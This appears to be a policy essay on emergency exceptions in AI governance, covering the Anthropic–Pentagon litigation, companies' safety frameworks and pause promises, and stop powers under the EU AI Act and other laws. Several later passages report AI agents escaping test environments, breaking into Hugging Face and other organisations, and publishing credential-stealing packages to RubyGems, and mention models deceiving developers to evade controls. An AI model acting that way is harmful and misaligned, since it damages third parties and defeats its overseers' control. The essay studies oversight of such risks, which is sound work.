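In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin granted a preliminary injunction on 26 March blocking the president's order, Hegseth's announcement and the designation under section 3252. Lin found that the Pentagon had probably punished Anthropic for its public criticism, which the First Amendment protects. According to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation* (2026), Lin relied on the Pentagon's own records, in which it complained of the company's "hostile manner through the press". The injunction left the Pentagon free to stop buying Claude by ordinary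 lawful means.

On 8 April three judges of the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the other designation while they considered the case. The D.C. Circuit's *Order* (2026) called the legal questions "novel and difficult" and left them undecided for the time being. The judges accepted that Anthropic would probably suffer unrecoverable losses. But they thought a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company mattered less than forcing the military to keep an unwanted supplier of vital technology during a war. They also said they would not lightly override the Pentagon on national security, which is similar to the deference Posner and Vermeule recommend. They did speed up the case, with a hearing on 19 May.

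In its order, the court weighed the company's financial interests against the military's needs. It gave no weight to the interests of the people the limits were meant to protect, such as Americans whose data the government might search. Those people were not parties to the case, and a supplier suing over a lost contract is not well placed to represent them.

### Why Lin struck down one designation

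By the time Lin gave final judgment on 27 August, the government had abandoned much of its original case. Its only written rationale was a four-page memo by Michael, dated 2 March, one business day after Hegseth had announced the decision. The memo warned that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during an operation. Anthropic's witnesses explained that the company cannot reach a model once the Pentagon has installed it, and the government offered no evidence to contradict them. The government argued instead that Anthropic might corrupt a future version, but conceded that Claude itself was no riskier than any other "black box" model.

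Lin ruled for Anthropic on three main grounds:

- **Free speech.** The talks had been private and courteous for months. Hegseth raised the designation only after the dispute became public, and the punishment came a day after Amodei's statement, in posts attacking the company's "rhetoric" and "ideology".
- **Due process.** Anthropic had no chance to respond first, although it could easily have corrected the mistake about access. Nor had the government shown any urgency, since it controls when a new model goes into use.
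- **The statute.** Openly insisting on contract terms is not sabotage by an adversary. The Pentagon had also skipped required steps. It never discussed less intrusive measures, and the risk assessment came from Michael, who was negotiating the contract, instead of the under secretary for intelligence.

The government did not defend Hegseth's ban on all commercial dealings with Anthropic and conceded that no statute authorised it. Lin rejected one of the company's claims, that the president had exceeded his constitutional powers, because Anthropic had barely argued it.

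A week later, on 3 September, Michael posted that Anthropic "is still a designated Supply Chain Risk". This was correct, because Lin had struck down only the designation under section 3252 and the other was still in force, but Michael did not mention that the Pentagon had just lost on one of the two. Washington Examiner's *Pentagon confirms Anthropic remains a ‘supply chain risk’ despite court ruling* (2026) wrongly presented his post as contradicting Lin's ruling.

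### Why the D.C. Circuit upheld the other

The D.C. Circuit ruled two to one for the Pentagon on 25 September. The decision depended on the meaning of "manipulate". Judge Gregory Katsas held that Anthropic manipulates Claude whenever it trains the model to refuse certain tasks. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes the majority as saying the law concerns "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". The judges did not doubt the company's "noble intentions", and had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions under the narrower statute.

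Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that "otherwise manipulate" should mean something hostile or deceptive because it appears in a list that begins with sabotage and malicious functions. On the majority's reading, the government could designate any contractor that enforces a lawful restriction the government dislikes. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* adds that a software company might qualify for designation merely because it can send out updates or cut off customers who do not pay. Henderson's reading fits the rest of the list better and leaves the statute with some limits. The majority could answer that Congress wrote "adversary" in 2010 but "any person" in 2018, and presumably meant the later wording to cover more.

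The two courts also drew opposite conclusions from the same facts. Lin treated the continuing contract talks as a sign that the Pentagon did not believe its own warnings. The D.C. Circuit took the Pentagon's pursuit of a deal, despite Anthropic's years of advocacy, as a sign that the Pentagon was not retaliating. The majority's inference explains why the Pentagon dropped Claude, since a customer may reject terms it dislikes, but not the president's government-wide ban or Hegseth's attempted boycott, both of which went far beyond replacing a supplier.

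They also disagreed about urgency. The D.C. Circuit accepted that the Pentagon had to act quickly and that a hearing afterwards was enough, yet the Pentagon had given itself 180 days to remove the software. According to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*, Anthropic's later petition quotes the majority as finding that an earlier hearing "would not have affected" Hegseth's decision. That is plausible if the refusal to change the contract was the real reason for the decision. But it is a poor general reason to excuse the lack of an earlier hearing, because officials would then owe less procedure the more stubborn they were.

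Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case on 13 October, and the government opposed the request on 18 November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the full court will probably grant the request, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. The request was still pending when Morse wrote on 20 November.

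### How much the courts could do

Lin blocked the broadest measures 27 days after Trump and Hegseth announced them, which is fast for a court. The D.C. Circuit took 200 days from the petition to its judgment, even on an accelerated schedule. On 5 March, the Pentagon's technology chief had ordered Claude removed within 180 days. That deadline passed on 1 September, more than three weeks before the court ruled. Even if Anthropic had won, the Pentagon would already have had time to replace Claude.

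Judicial review still achieved a good deal. The government had to give its reasons, and the most alarming one, that Anthropic could switch off Claude during a battle, did not hold up in the first months of litigation. The boycott and the government-wide ban are no longer in effect. The government withdrew the export order before any judge could examine it, so that order had no comparable review.

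But the Pentagon kept the part it needed most. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) says the government "only had to win once". When two laws authorise nearly the same measure, an official can use both, and the supplier must defeat each in a different court. The strict conditions of section 3252 then do little to protect a supplier that the secretary can also exclude under section 4713. If the majority's reading stands, courts will still hear such cases, but a supplier that restricts its own product will have trouble winning one, a situation Dyzenhaus would probably call a grey hole.

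Anthropic kept both limits despite the designation, but it lost its business with the Pentagon and its defence work with the Pentagon's contractors. It could afford the loss because investors valued the company at almost $2 trillion when it listed its shares in November. A small developer that depended on military contracts might have given way before the deadline, which would have left the courts with nothing to review.

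## Emergency exceptions in AI companies' own safety rules

On 24 February 2026, the day Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic his ultimatum, the company also published a rewritten safety framework that left out an earlier promise to pause if safeguards fell behind. Anthropic's stated reason was competition among AI developers, not the Pentagon. No court or legislature had to approve the change, and a company that can repeal its own rule has little need for an emergency exception to it. The exceptions still matter because they show when a company expects to put safety second and what it thinks it would owe the public if it did.

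### Thresholds, safeguards and pauses

A safety framework usually sets capability thresholds, each describing something dangerous that a model might be able to do, and specifies the safeguards a developer must have ready once a model can do it. If a safeguard is missing, the developer holds back the model's release or stops developing it.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that improves itself, and sets two thresholds for each. In biology, a model reaches the "High" threshold if it can meaningfully help someone with basic training create a known threat. OpenAI must then have safeguards against misuse before it releases the model. A model reaches the "Critical" threshold if, for example, it could enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new pathogen. Such a model could be stolen or do damage from inside the company even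 if it were never released, so OpenAI promises to "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard.

*Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, a research organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, compares twelve companies' frameworks. Nine set conditions for halting a release, and eight set conditions for halting development. Amazon and xAI, for example, set conditions only for halting a release.

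### From rogue states to careless rivals

Anthropic published the first of these frameworks, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. The company's original commitment was that its system of safety levels "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if safety procedures could not keep up, as quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*.

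The 2023 policy also had an emergency clause. Anthropic could imagine loosening its restrictions substantially in an "extreme emergency", such as when a rogue state or another clearly bad actor was developing AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent, and AI would help with the defence. Competition from an ordinary commercial rival could hardly have met such a demanding test. The company would make its case in public as far as possible and would act only in consultation with governments, which is a weaker condition than needing their consent.

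By 2025, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* no longer required a rogue state or an imminent catastrophe for the exception to apply. Anthropic might lower its required safeguards if another developer passed, or was about to pass, a capability threshold without equivalent safeguards and so put the world at serious risk. It reasoned that its own addition to the danger would then be small. If it lowered them, it would acknowledge the overall risk from AI systems, including its own, and press the US government to regulate.

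### What remains of the promise to pause

The February 2026 rewrite went further. It separated what Anthropic plans to do regardless of other companies from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since 8 July, keeps that separation. Anthropic states that it "cannot commit" to following the industry recommendations alone. It argues that if one developer paused while others carried on without strong protections, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". It concedes that this has not happened yet but considers it likely enough to prepare for. The 2025 exception let Anthropic lower its safeguards only if a rival had acted or was about to, whereas the 2026 rewrite dropped the general promise on the basis of a forecast.

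It still promises to delay development and release in two situations. Both concern "highly capable" models, roughly those that could replace its research staff or dramatically speed up AI progress:

- **Anthropic is clearly ahead.** If it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will wait until it can make a strong argument that it has contained the risk of catastrophe, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
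- **Every competitor is careful.** If it has strong evidence that all developers of such models can make that argument, it will wait until its own protections are at least as good as theirs.

In the most likely crisis, which falls between these two cases, several developers are close together and at least one is careless or too secretive for anyone to judge. Anthropic has not promised to delay in that situation. It says it would "strongly consider" a pause, and Anthropic (2026) clarified in April that the company remains free to pause whenever it sees fit. In 2025 the company needed evidence that a rival was dangerous before it could drop its promise to delay, whereas the promise now applies only if the company has evidence that its rivals are far behind or safe.

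The new policy improves on the old one's procedure. The chief executive and a designated safety officer normally decide whether a risk is acceptable. But if the decision to go ahead depends heavily on a comparison with rivals, the board of directors and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees intended to be independent of investors, must both approve it. Anthropic must also explain how its models and protections compare with its competitors', what the benefits of continuing are, and what it has done to warn the public and seek regulation. The approval requirement adds a second decision-maker, which the 2023 and 2025 exceptions lacked, but the board and the trust both belong to the company.

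The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* reported that many close observers believed Anthropic had broken its word, and that some now considered all such commitments worthless. In an earlier case, Anthropic had promised in 2023 to define its fourth level of safeguards before any model reached the third. The company released Claude Opus 4 at the third level in May 2025 without the detailed warning tests it had promised for the fourth, according to Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*. A spokesperson called the 2023 policy "outdated" and pointed to an October 2024 revision.

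Anthropic can fairly reply that it always called the policy a living document and that it published its reasons for the 2026 change. That answers a charge of deceit, but it does less to make the next promise reliable, because a promise to pause is useful only if Anthropic keeps it even when pausing would hurt its business.

### How OpenAI and Google DeepMind treat a dangerous rival

OpenAI has kept its general promise but added an exception. It may lower the safeguards it requires of itself against a particular danger if another developer builds or releases a system with High or Critical capability in that area without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first "rigorously confirm" that this has happened, so a forecast is not enough. It must also judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, announce the change publicly, remain more protective than the other developer,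 and share information to support that claim.

These conditions are the most exact in any of the texts, but the last is hard to check. Developers keep many of their safeguards secret, so OpenAI may have to guess at a competitor's protections when comparing them with its own.

OpenAI also takes rivals' models into account in its routine safety decisions. Whenever its Safety Advisory Group, a committee of company leaders, judges whether safeguards are sufficient, it considers the "baseline risk from other deployments". The framework does not apply the exception's conditions to this judgement, so a competitor's dangerous model could make OpenAI's existing safeguards look sufficient without OpenAI announcing that it had lowered its standard. The group makes recommendations, OpenAI's leadership decides, and a board committee oversees the decision.

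The 2025 text of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework sets fewer conditions for an exception. It describes certain protections as recommendations for the whole industry, because they do little for society unless every relevant developer adopts them, and adds that Google DeepMind's own adoption may depend on what the others do. Under this wording, the company could decline to adopt those protections because other developers had not adopted them, even if no rival had crossed a threshold, and it would not have to announce the decision.

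None of the companies has said when it would have to restore safeguards it had lowered.

### The argument from marginal risk

All these clauses rest on the argument that the total danger from AI is what matters, and that one more model adds little to it if a rival creates the danger anyway. Companies call the added danger the marginal risk.

The argument is sound for some dangers. If a terrorist group wants instructions for making a pathogen, and a careless company already offers a model that will provide them, a second model without safeguards gives the group little extra help, at least until someone shuts down the first.

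The argument is much weaker where each developer's model is a separate source of danger, as it may be with loss of control. Suppose, for illustration, that each developer adds an independent 1 percent chance of catastrophe. The chance that *n* developers all avoid catastrophe is 0.99ⁿ, so the total risk is 1 − 0.99ⁿ.

| Developers | Total risk | Added by the last developer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 percent | 1.00 points |
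| 2 | 2.0 percent | 0.99 points |
| 5 | 4.9 percent | 0.96 points |
| 10 | 9.6 percent | 0.91 points |
| 20 | 18.2 percent | 0.83 points |

The fifth developer's model adds 0.96 points to the 3.9 percent risk that the other four already create, almost as much as it would add if there were no other developers. Each of the five can truthfully excuse itself by pointing to the risk from the other four, but together they produce a risk of about 4.9 percent. To keep the total at 1 percent, each would have to cut its own risk to about 0.2 percent, and no single company can do that for the others.

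Real risks are not fully independent. If all five models shared one flaw and failed together, the total risk would be 1 percent and the fifth model would add nothing. The incidents of 2026 suggest that the risks partly overlap. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* lists break-ins at outside organisations by models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. Several happened during tests of hacking ability, so the causes were similar, but the victims were different, and OpenAI's intrusion did not make Anthropic's less serious. Before a company relies on marginal risk, it should have to show that its model would replace a rival's danger rather than add to it. OpenAI's condition that overall risk must not "meaningfully" increase could require this, but the framework gives no figure, and a developer could argue that an increase of 0.96 points is not meaningful.

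The companies' main reply is that if a careful developer holds back, a careless one may take the lead. If a careful company adds a 1 percent risk and a careless one adds 3 percent, the total is 3.97 percent. If the careful company stops and nothing else changes, the total falls to 3 percent. But the careless company may gain customers, researchers and influence over industry standards, and take bigger risks as a result. Stopping reduces the total only if the careless company's risk stays below 3.97 percent, so if that risk rises to 5 percent, the careful company has made the world more dangerous by stopping.

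The reply can be right, but it depends on how long the pause lasts and on an estimate of how rivals will behave, made by a company that earns money if the answer is to continue. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Amodei puts leading American companies only a few months apart, and Chinese models generally six to twelve months behind American ones. In a six-week pause, a leading American company would lose a noticeable part of its lead over domestic competitors and much less of its lead over China, while in a year-long pause it could lose both leads.

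One company's use of an exception may also lead others to use theirs. If OpenAI lowers its safeguards to just above those of the most careless developer, a third company can cite OpenAI's new level when it lowers its own. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, warns that competition may push companies to release models that cross their own risk thresholds because others will release similar ones anyway. It wants government guidance on the problem.

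### What the companies did in 2026

Employees made the first large public move on 28 July, when they published "Pacing the Frontier", a statement asking the US government to help build the tools to slow AI development if that ever became necessary, as Nolan (2026) reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*. The statement did not ask for an immediate slowdown. Willison (2026) reports 1,324 signatories, including OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. OpenAI endorsed the idea that the world might one day need to pace AI development. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) described the industry as agreeing that a slowdown might soon be necessary and that no laboratory could risk one alone.

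Within weeks, OpenAI slowed its development unilaterally. On 7 August, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), it said it could not rule out that its upcoming model Astra had reached the Critical threshold for cyberattacks. Eleven days later, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), it disclosed that it had paused reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards, for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) called this the company's first pause for safety reasons and noted that OpenAI's policy had committed it to pausing at the Critical threshold. OpenAI did not cite its exception for dangerous rivals.

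This is the best evidence that a company's own rule can restrain it, but it is not conclusive. The Hugging Face break-in in July had already given OpenAI reason to stop. OpenAI also continued some training and testing of Astra under stricter security, and it released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, less than four weeks after the first warning. The framework requires a halt only until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards, and OpenAI itself writes the specification and decides whether it is adequate. Outsiders cannot easily tell whether the company obeyed its rule or interpreted it in its own favour.

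One measure OpenAI adopted that month is an emergency stop procedure. If automated monitors flag a likely breach of a critical security boundary, they alert the safety, security and research teams. If the teams cannot confirm within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. The teams are therefore expected to pause when they are unsure, whereas the clauses on rivals allow a company to weaken its safeguards on its own judgement.

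In September Pachocki wrote that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep "scaling at maximum speed for much longer" (Axios, *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*, 2026). The same month Amodei called in an essay for the industry to slow down so that safety measures could catch up. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, backed the call and promised to match Anthropic's commitment on evaluators (Constantin, *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down*, 2026). Amodei also wanted a US antitrust waiver. Without one, competitors that agree to delay their products risk looking like a cartel. At the end of September OpenAI held back another model, GPT-6.1 Astra, after its researchers raised safety concerns.

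Anthropic's training delay, which Amodei announced on 30 November, runs until January at the earliest. The company is moving more than 100 additional employees to safety and security work and has fixed over 18,000 security problems in its internal systems. IANS's *Anthropic delays next AI model for safety work* quotes Amodei as saying the company will extend the delay if it is "not satisfied" with its progress by January. Smaller research projects continue. When a newly trained model advances capabilities, the company will also experiment with waiting 14 days before using it to help build a more powerful successor, so that researchers have time to examine it first.

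Amodei wants the law to require a much longer wait for such work, initially 60 to 90 days. The difference fits the company's argument about competition, since Anthropic would accept a long delay if everyone had to observe it but will try only a short one alone. The training delay shows the limits of that argument, because a leading developer was able to wait at least six weeks without any agreement with its rivals, and did so eleven days after listing its shares.

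OpenAI published its own statement within hours. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026) describes a proposal by Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, for flexible limits on how far a superintelligent system could surpass humans. According to Yicai's *两大AI巨头同日呼吁放缓AI研发* (2026), a Chinese news report on both announcements, the limits would rise as safety techniques matured, and developers would have to prove their safeguards before each new step. OpenAI also disclosed that it had paused training and testing of its most powerful models in September, which put it at a real competitive disadvantage. Such a limit would need an agreed measure of how far a system surpasses people, and someone other than its developer to apply it.

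Anthropic's delay was voluntary rather than required by a rule. Amodei said the company had chosen to hold itself to a higher standard. Anthropic can also choose to speed up again, and it alone will decide in January whether its progress is satisfactory.

### Who could hold a company to its promises

Anthropic's board must consult the Long-Term Benefit Trust before changing the company's safety policy, but it does not need the trust's agreement. The company must publish each new version by the day it takes effect, but does not have to publish it earlier. It has issued nine versions since 2023, five of them between February and July 2026. Most of the recent changes were small, and one strengthened the trust, which can now demand an outside review of the company's risk reports and must approve the reviewers. The reviewers may publish their disagreements, but they cannot stop a model. About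 once a year, Anthropic also commissions an outside check of whether it followed its own procedures, but not of whether its decisions were safe.

Employees know the most about whether a company keeps its safety commitments. Anthropic shares its unredacted risk reports with at least 200 of its employees, accepts anonymous complaints about violations and promises not to retaliate. CSET points out that the law may not protect employees who report a broken voluntary commitment, because ordinary whistleblower laws cover illegal conduct and breaking such a commitment is often legal. It proposes a secure line for staff to tell a government body when a company's actions do not match what it committed to.

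Shareholders have some power over a listed company because they can sue over materially false statements. But it is hard to call a plan false when the company openly reserves the right to change it, and investors who want faster growth may prefer that it change. Competitors could hold each other to a joint pledge if antitrust law allowed one, though each would need a way to verify that the others were complying. Amodei's proposed embedded evaluators, independent experts with the same access as employees, could provide that verification.

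A legal duty would be harder for a company to revise away than its own rules. California already requires large developers to comply with the safety frameworks they publish, but a company can decide which promises to include in the document it writes for regulators. OpenAI publishes a separate Frontier Governance Framework for its legal duties. OpenAI (2026) says this document applies the relevant parts of the Preparedness Framework, which includes practices that go beyond the law. Anthropic also addresses California's requirements in separate documents. Regulators may therefore be unable to enforce the companies' strongest promises. Amodei argued in November that only legislation could make every company comply.

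## Emergency provisions in the EU AI Act and other AI laws in force

Several governments have binding AI laws, but few of these laws let anyone stop a system. Perez found binding requirements for stopping systems in seven instruments: the European Union's AI Act, two Chinese measures on AI services, two South Korean acts, Vietnam's AI law and a Californian act on labelling AI-generated content. Only the EU's act has a binding provision for withdrawing a general-purpose model, the kind that underlies chatbots and agents.

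The AI Act, which the EU adopted in 2024, has separate rules for models and for the systems that companies build on them, such as hospital triage software that uses a language model. Systems that the Act classes as high-risk must pass a conformity assessment, a check against the legal requirements, before they go on sale or into use. Developers of the most powerful models must assess and reduce large-scale dangers such as cyberattacks and loss of control. Most of the Act's emergency provisions apply only to systems or only to models.

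### Uses that the Act never covers

Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) sets out the Act as the EU amended it in July. The Act does not apply to AI systems supplied or used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes". This exclusion covers private contractors as well as armies. It has no end date, and no one has to declare an emergency or give reasons to use it. The Act also does not affect each member state's powers over national security. It would not stop a European defence ministry from demanding a system without limits on autonomous weapons, as the Pentagon did.

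The word "exclusively" is the main limit on the exclusion. A company that sells the same system to an army and to hospitals must still follow the Act when it supplies the hospitals. The exclusion also mentions systems but not models, so a developer probably cannot free a general-purpose model from the Act just by licensing it to a defence ministry.

### Using a system before its assessment is finished

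Article 46 of the Act provides a conditional emergency waiver. Its main rule, as given in RGPD's *Article 46*, is that a national regulator may, on a justified request, authorise the use of a specific high-risk system before its conformity assessment is complete. The reasons must be exceptional and concern public security, life and health, the environment, or key industrial and infrastructural assets. The authorisation covers one country for a limited period, during which the assessment must continue.

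In an urgent case, police and civil protection authorities may start using the system first and ask for permission during or after its use. If the regulator refuses, they must stop immediately and discard all the results. For example, if a civil protection agency uses an unassessed system to rank emergency calls during a flood and the regulator refuses permission three days later, the agency must discard the rankings, but its crews will already have gone to some houses before others. Discarding the results would do more good in a police investigation if officers had not yet acted on the system's list of suspects.

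The ordinary version of Article 46 does well on the five questions because someone other than the user decides, on listed grounds and for a limited time. The urgent version allows the first use without an independent check, even though that is when a dangerous system could do irreversible harm. Neither version excuses a frontier developer from its duty to assess a model's large-scale risks. Officials need no permission for a use they can describe as purely a matter of national security, so they have a reason to describe it that way. Article 46 also has little to waive for now, because the July amendments deferred the dates for the high-risk rules, as *The 47 recitals of the Digital Omnibus on AI* notes.

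### What a developer must report

Developers of the most powerful models must report serious incidents "without undue delay" to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces the rules on models. The Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* (2026) points out that legislators wrote the definition of a serious incident for AI systems and did not adapt it when they added the rules on models. The definition covers death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of fundamental rights law, and serious harm to property or the environment. The break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents does not clearly fit any of these. Hugging Face is not critical infrastructure under EU law, and "property" appears to mean physical objects.

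The Commission's guidelines fill part of the gap by adding serious cybersecurity breaches. So does the Code of Practice, which developers can voluntarily sign and follow to show that they comply with the Act. Neither document binds a court, so a developer that reads the definition narrowly can withhold a warning sign from the Commission without clearly breaking the law. OpenAI reported the Hugging Face incident but not one in May, when its agents flooded RubyGems, a public software registry, with hundreds of packages, some of which tried to steal users' credentials.

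### How quickly the Commission can act

The European Commission can enforce the rules on general-purpose models from 2 August 2026, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). It can demand documents and evaluate a model itself or through independent experts. Under *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), it can ask for as much access as the developer's own employees have, including access to the weights and servers. It can also make the developer turn off logging that would show what the evaluators are doing. These powers make officials less likely to have to rely on the developer's account of its own model. However, an evaluation takes time, and the evidence it produces does not by itself stop the model from being developed or used.

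Under Article 93 of the EU AI Act, the Commission may request that a developer reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall a model. It can request risk reduction only after an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern" about a systemic risk. A request to withdraw a model need only be "necessary and appropriate", so the more drastic measure has the lower threshold. A cooperative company could withdraw a model within hours of such a request.

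A company that refuses risks a fine of up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. According to the European Commission's *Article 101* (2026), the Commission must first tell the company its preliminary findings and hear its reply, and the EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine. The company has at least 21 days to reply. A developer that thinks it is in a race could keep its model on sale for those weeks and treat the fine as a cost.

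The implementing regulation also lets the Commission order interim measures before it opens formal proceedings if there is an urgent risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects. The Commission can keep a model off the market on a prima facie finding, meaning that the evidence at first sight shows a breach of the Act. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*, this power took effect on 10 August 2026.

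Developers still have the procedural rights in the EU's general law on product surveillance, according to a recital quoted by Springlex (2024). That law normally gives a company ten working days to respond. In an urgent case, an authority may act first, but it must hear the company soon afterwards and promptly review the measure.

Interim measures are the closest thing the EU has to an emergency stop for frontier models, but they have three weaknesses. The Commission can impose them only if there are signs that the developer broke the Act, so it could not use them against a dangerous model whose developer had followed every rule. The regulation also sets no expiry date for a measure and no test for lifting it. Finally, the legal basis can be challenged. The Act authorised the Commission to write detailed rules for evaluations and fines, and the article on withdrawal mentions only requests.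 A developer could argue that the Commission used a procedural regulation to give itself a power that legislators never granted, much as the importers argued against President Trump's tariffs.

The table compares the Act's main powers by speed.

| Power | Who can use it | Fast enough for an emergency? |
|---|---|---|
| Suspend use of a high-risk system | The organisation using it | Yes, but other users can carry on |
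| Correct, withdraw or recall a high-risk system | A national regulator | Often not, since the company may get up to 15 working days to act first |
| Evaluate a model | The Commission | No, though it may provide the evidence for a later stop |
| Request withdrawal of a model | The Commission | Yes, if the company cooperates |
| Order interim measures | The Commission | Yes, if it can already point to a likely breach |
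| Fine the developer | The Commission | No |

Even the fast powers over models cover only the EU market. If a model were copying itself between servers in Texas, the Commission could stop its developer from offering it to Europeans but could not make anyone switch off the servers. The Act requires high-risk systems to have a "stop" button or something similar, but Perez points out that only the people overseeing the system for its user may use it, and that no public authority can order them to.

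### The agents that left their test environments

The Commission may soon test these powers. In December 2026, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies that month or in January. The proceedings would concern the Hugging Face break-in and attacks on three other organisations by a Claude model that reached the internet during testing. A Commission spokesperson said it had "only sent requests for information" so far and was assessing the replies.

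This procedure is far from an emergency response. Both companies briefed the Commission before the incidents became public in July, according to The Indian Express's *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*, but the Commission did not send its formal questions until October. Some of the delay is understandable. The Commission's enforcement powers did not begin until August, and the intrusions were already over, so the investigation could move more slowly than an attempt to stop a continuing one.

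The companies' best defence may be that the Act does not apply. It excludes research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, and also models that exist only for scientific research. OpenAI has described the internal model mainly responsible for the break-in as "not intended for public release". On a literal reading, the Act did not cover the test or that model.

A Commission official gave a broader reading in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*, saying that the Commission will not apply the rules during testing but that the Act applies once a model escapes and affects the EU market. This makes sense as policy, since an agent's attack harms the people whose servers it hits even if the agent was meant to stay in a laboratory. But the exclusion contains no exception for escapes. Its exception for testing in real-world conditions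 fits a planned trial outside the laboratory better than an accident.

The Commission has a stronger argument in OpenAI's case. The Institute for Law & AI notes that agents running GPT-5.6 Sol also took part, and OpenAI released that model to the public on 9 July, while the incident was under way. Some legal scholars also argue that a developer who intends to sell a model in the EU must follow the Act from the start of development, even though the Commission can enforce the rules only after launch. Bloomberg's sources suggested that the Commission could also treat the escapes as a failure to assess risks during internal research.

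These arguments would not help much with a model that its developer never sells, because the Commission cannot withdraw a model from the market if it was never there. A developer may keep its most capable model for internal use and test it with fewer safeguards, so a loss of control could well begin with a model that the Act barely covers.

### Reports without a power to halt in California and New York

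California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require frontier developers to report critical safety incidents to the state. SB 53 is in force, and the current version of the RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. That is fast enough to be useful, but neither law gives the authority any power to interrupt the model. Perez notes that the laws also do not specify what the authority should do with the report or ensure that the authority has the expertise to understand it.

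Under California's SB 53, developers would not have to report many serious warnings. The Institute for Law & AI observes that three of the law's four kinds of critical incident require physical harm or a very large loss. The theft of a frontier model's weights counts only if it causes death or injury. Another category requires at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to evade controls, but only if this shows "materially increased catastrophic risk", and a developer can easily doubt that it does. The Hugging Face break-in killed nobody, so OpenAI's duty to report it in California would have depended on whether it showed such an increase in risk.

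SB 53 requires large developers to follow their published safety frameworks, so it also gives legal effect to the exceptions in those frameworks. Suppose a developer promises in its framework to hold back any model that could help someone build a biological weapon until certain safeguards are ready, unless a rival has already released a similar model without them. If a rival does so, the developer releases its own model, and California's attorney general sues, the developer can argue in its defence that it followed its framework, including the exception it wrote for itself.

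The attorney general could still dispute whether the rival's model was similar. OpenAI's policy requires the company to "rigorously confirm" a rival's conduct, and a court could examine whether it had done so if that promise appears in the framework the law covers. If the framework merely allows the company to consider what others are doing, a court has almost nothing to enforce. The duty therefore gives companies a reason to keep their exceptions vague.

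The EU's Code of Practice has a similar weakness. Its signatories promise to hold back, restrict or withdraw models with unacceptable systemic risks, but each signatory decides for itself which risks are acceptable, much like under a self-judging clause. However, the Commission can reach its own view and request withdrawal under the Act, while California has no such power under SB 53.

### South Korea's "emergency shutdown"

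Article 60 of South Korea's 2020 Framework Act on Intelligent Informatization lets the head of any central government agency request an "emergency shutdown" of a running system if this is necessary "to prevent imminent harm to people's lives or bodies". Developers, service providers and users must comply unless they have good cause not to, so the request is closer to an order than the American requests for restraint were.

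The trigger is one of the best in any AI law because an official can act on the danger without first proving that the company broke a rule, and the company does not decide whether the danger exists. Perez found only one other risk-based trigger that does not depend on the company's judgement, in the transitional rules of Vietnam's AI law.

The provision does not specify which agency should act, so two agencies could make conflicting requests. It also does not define good cause, specify who resolves disputes about it, or set conditions for restarting the system. Developers do not have to build the means to shut a system down, since the science minister may only recommend that they do. South Korea's newer AI law, in force since January 2026, lets the minister order a company to end a violation after an investigation, but it mentions emergency shutdown only in a provision on funding research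 into how it might work. An official could therefore lawfully request a shutdown that the company had no technical means of carrying out.

Vietnam's law assigns responsibilities more clearly. After a serious incident, developers and providers must fix, suspend or recall the system and notify the authorities, and the responsible state agency can also require a suspension.

### How often anyone stops a harmful system

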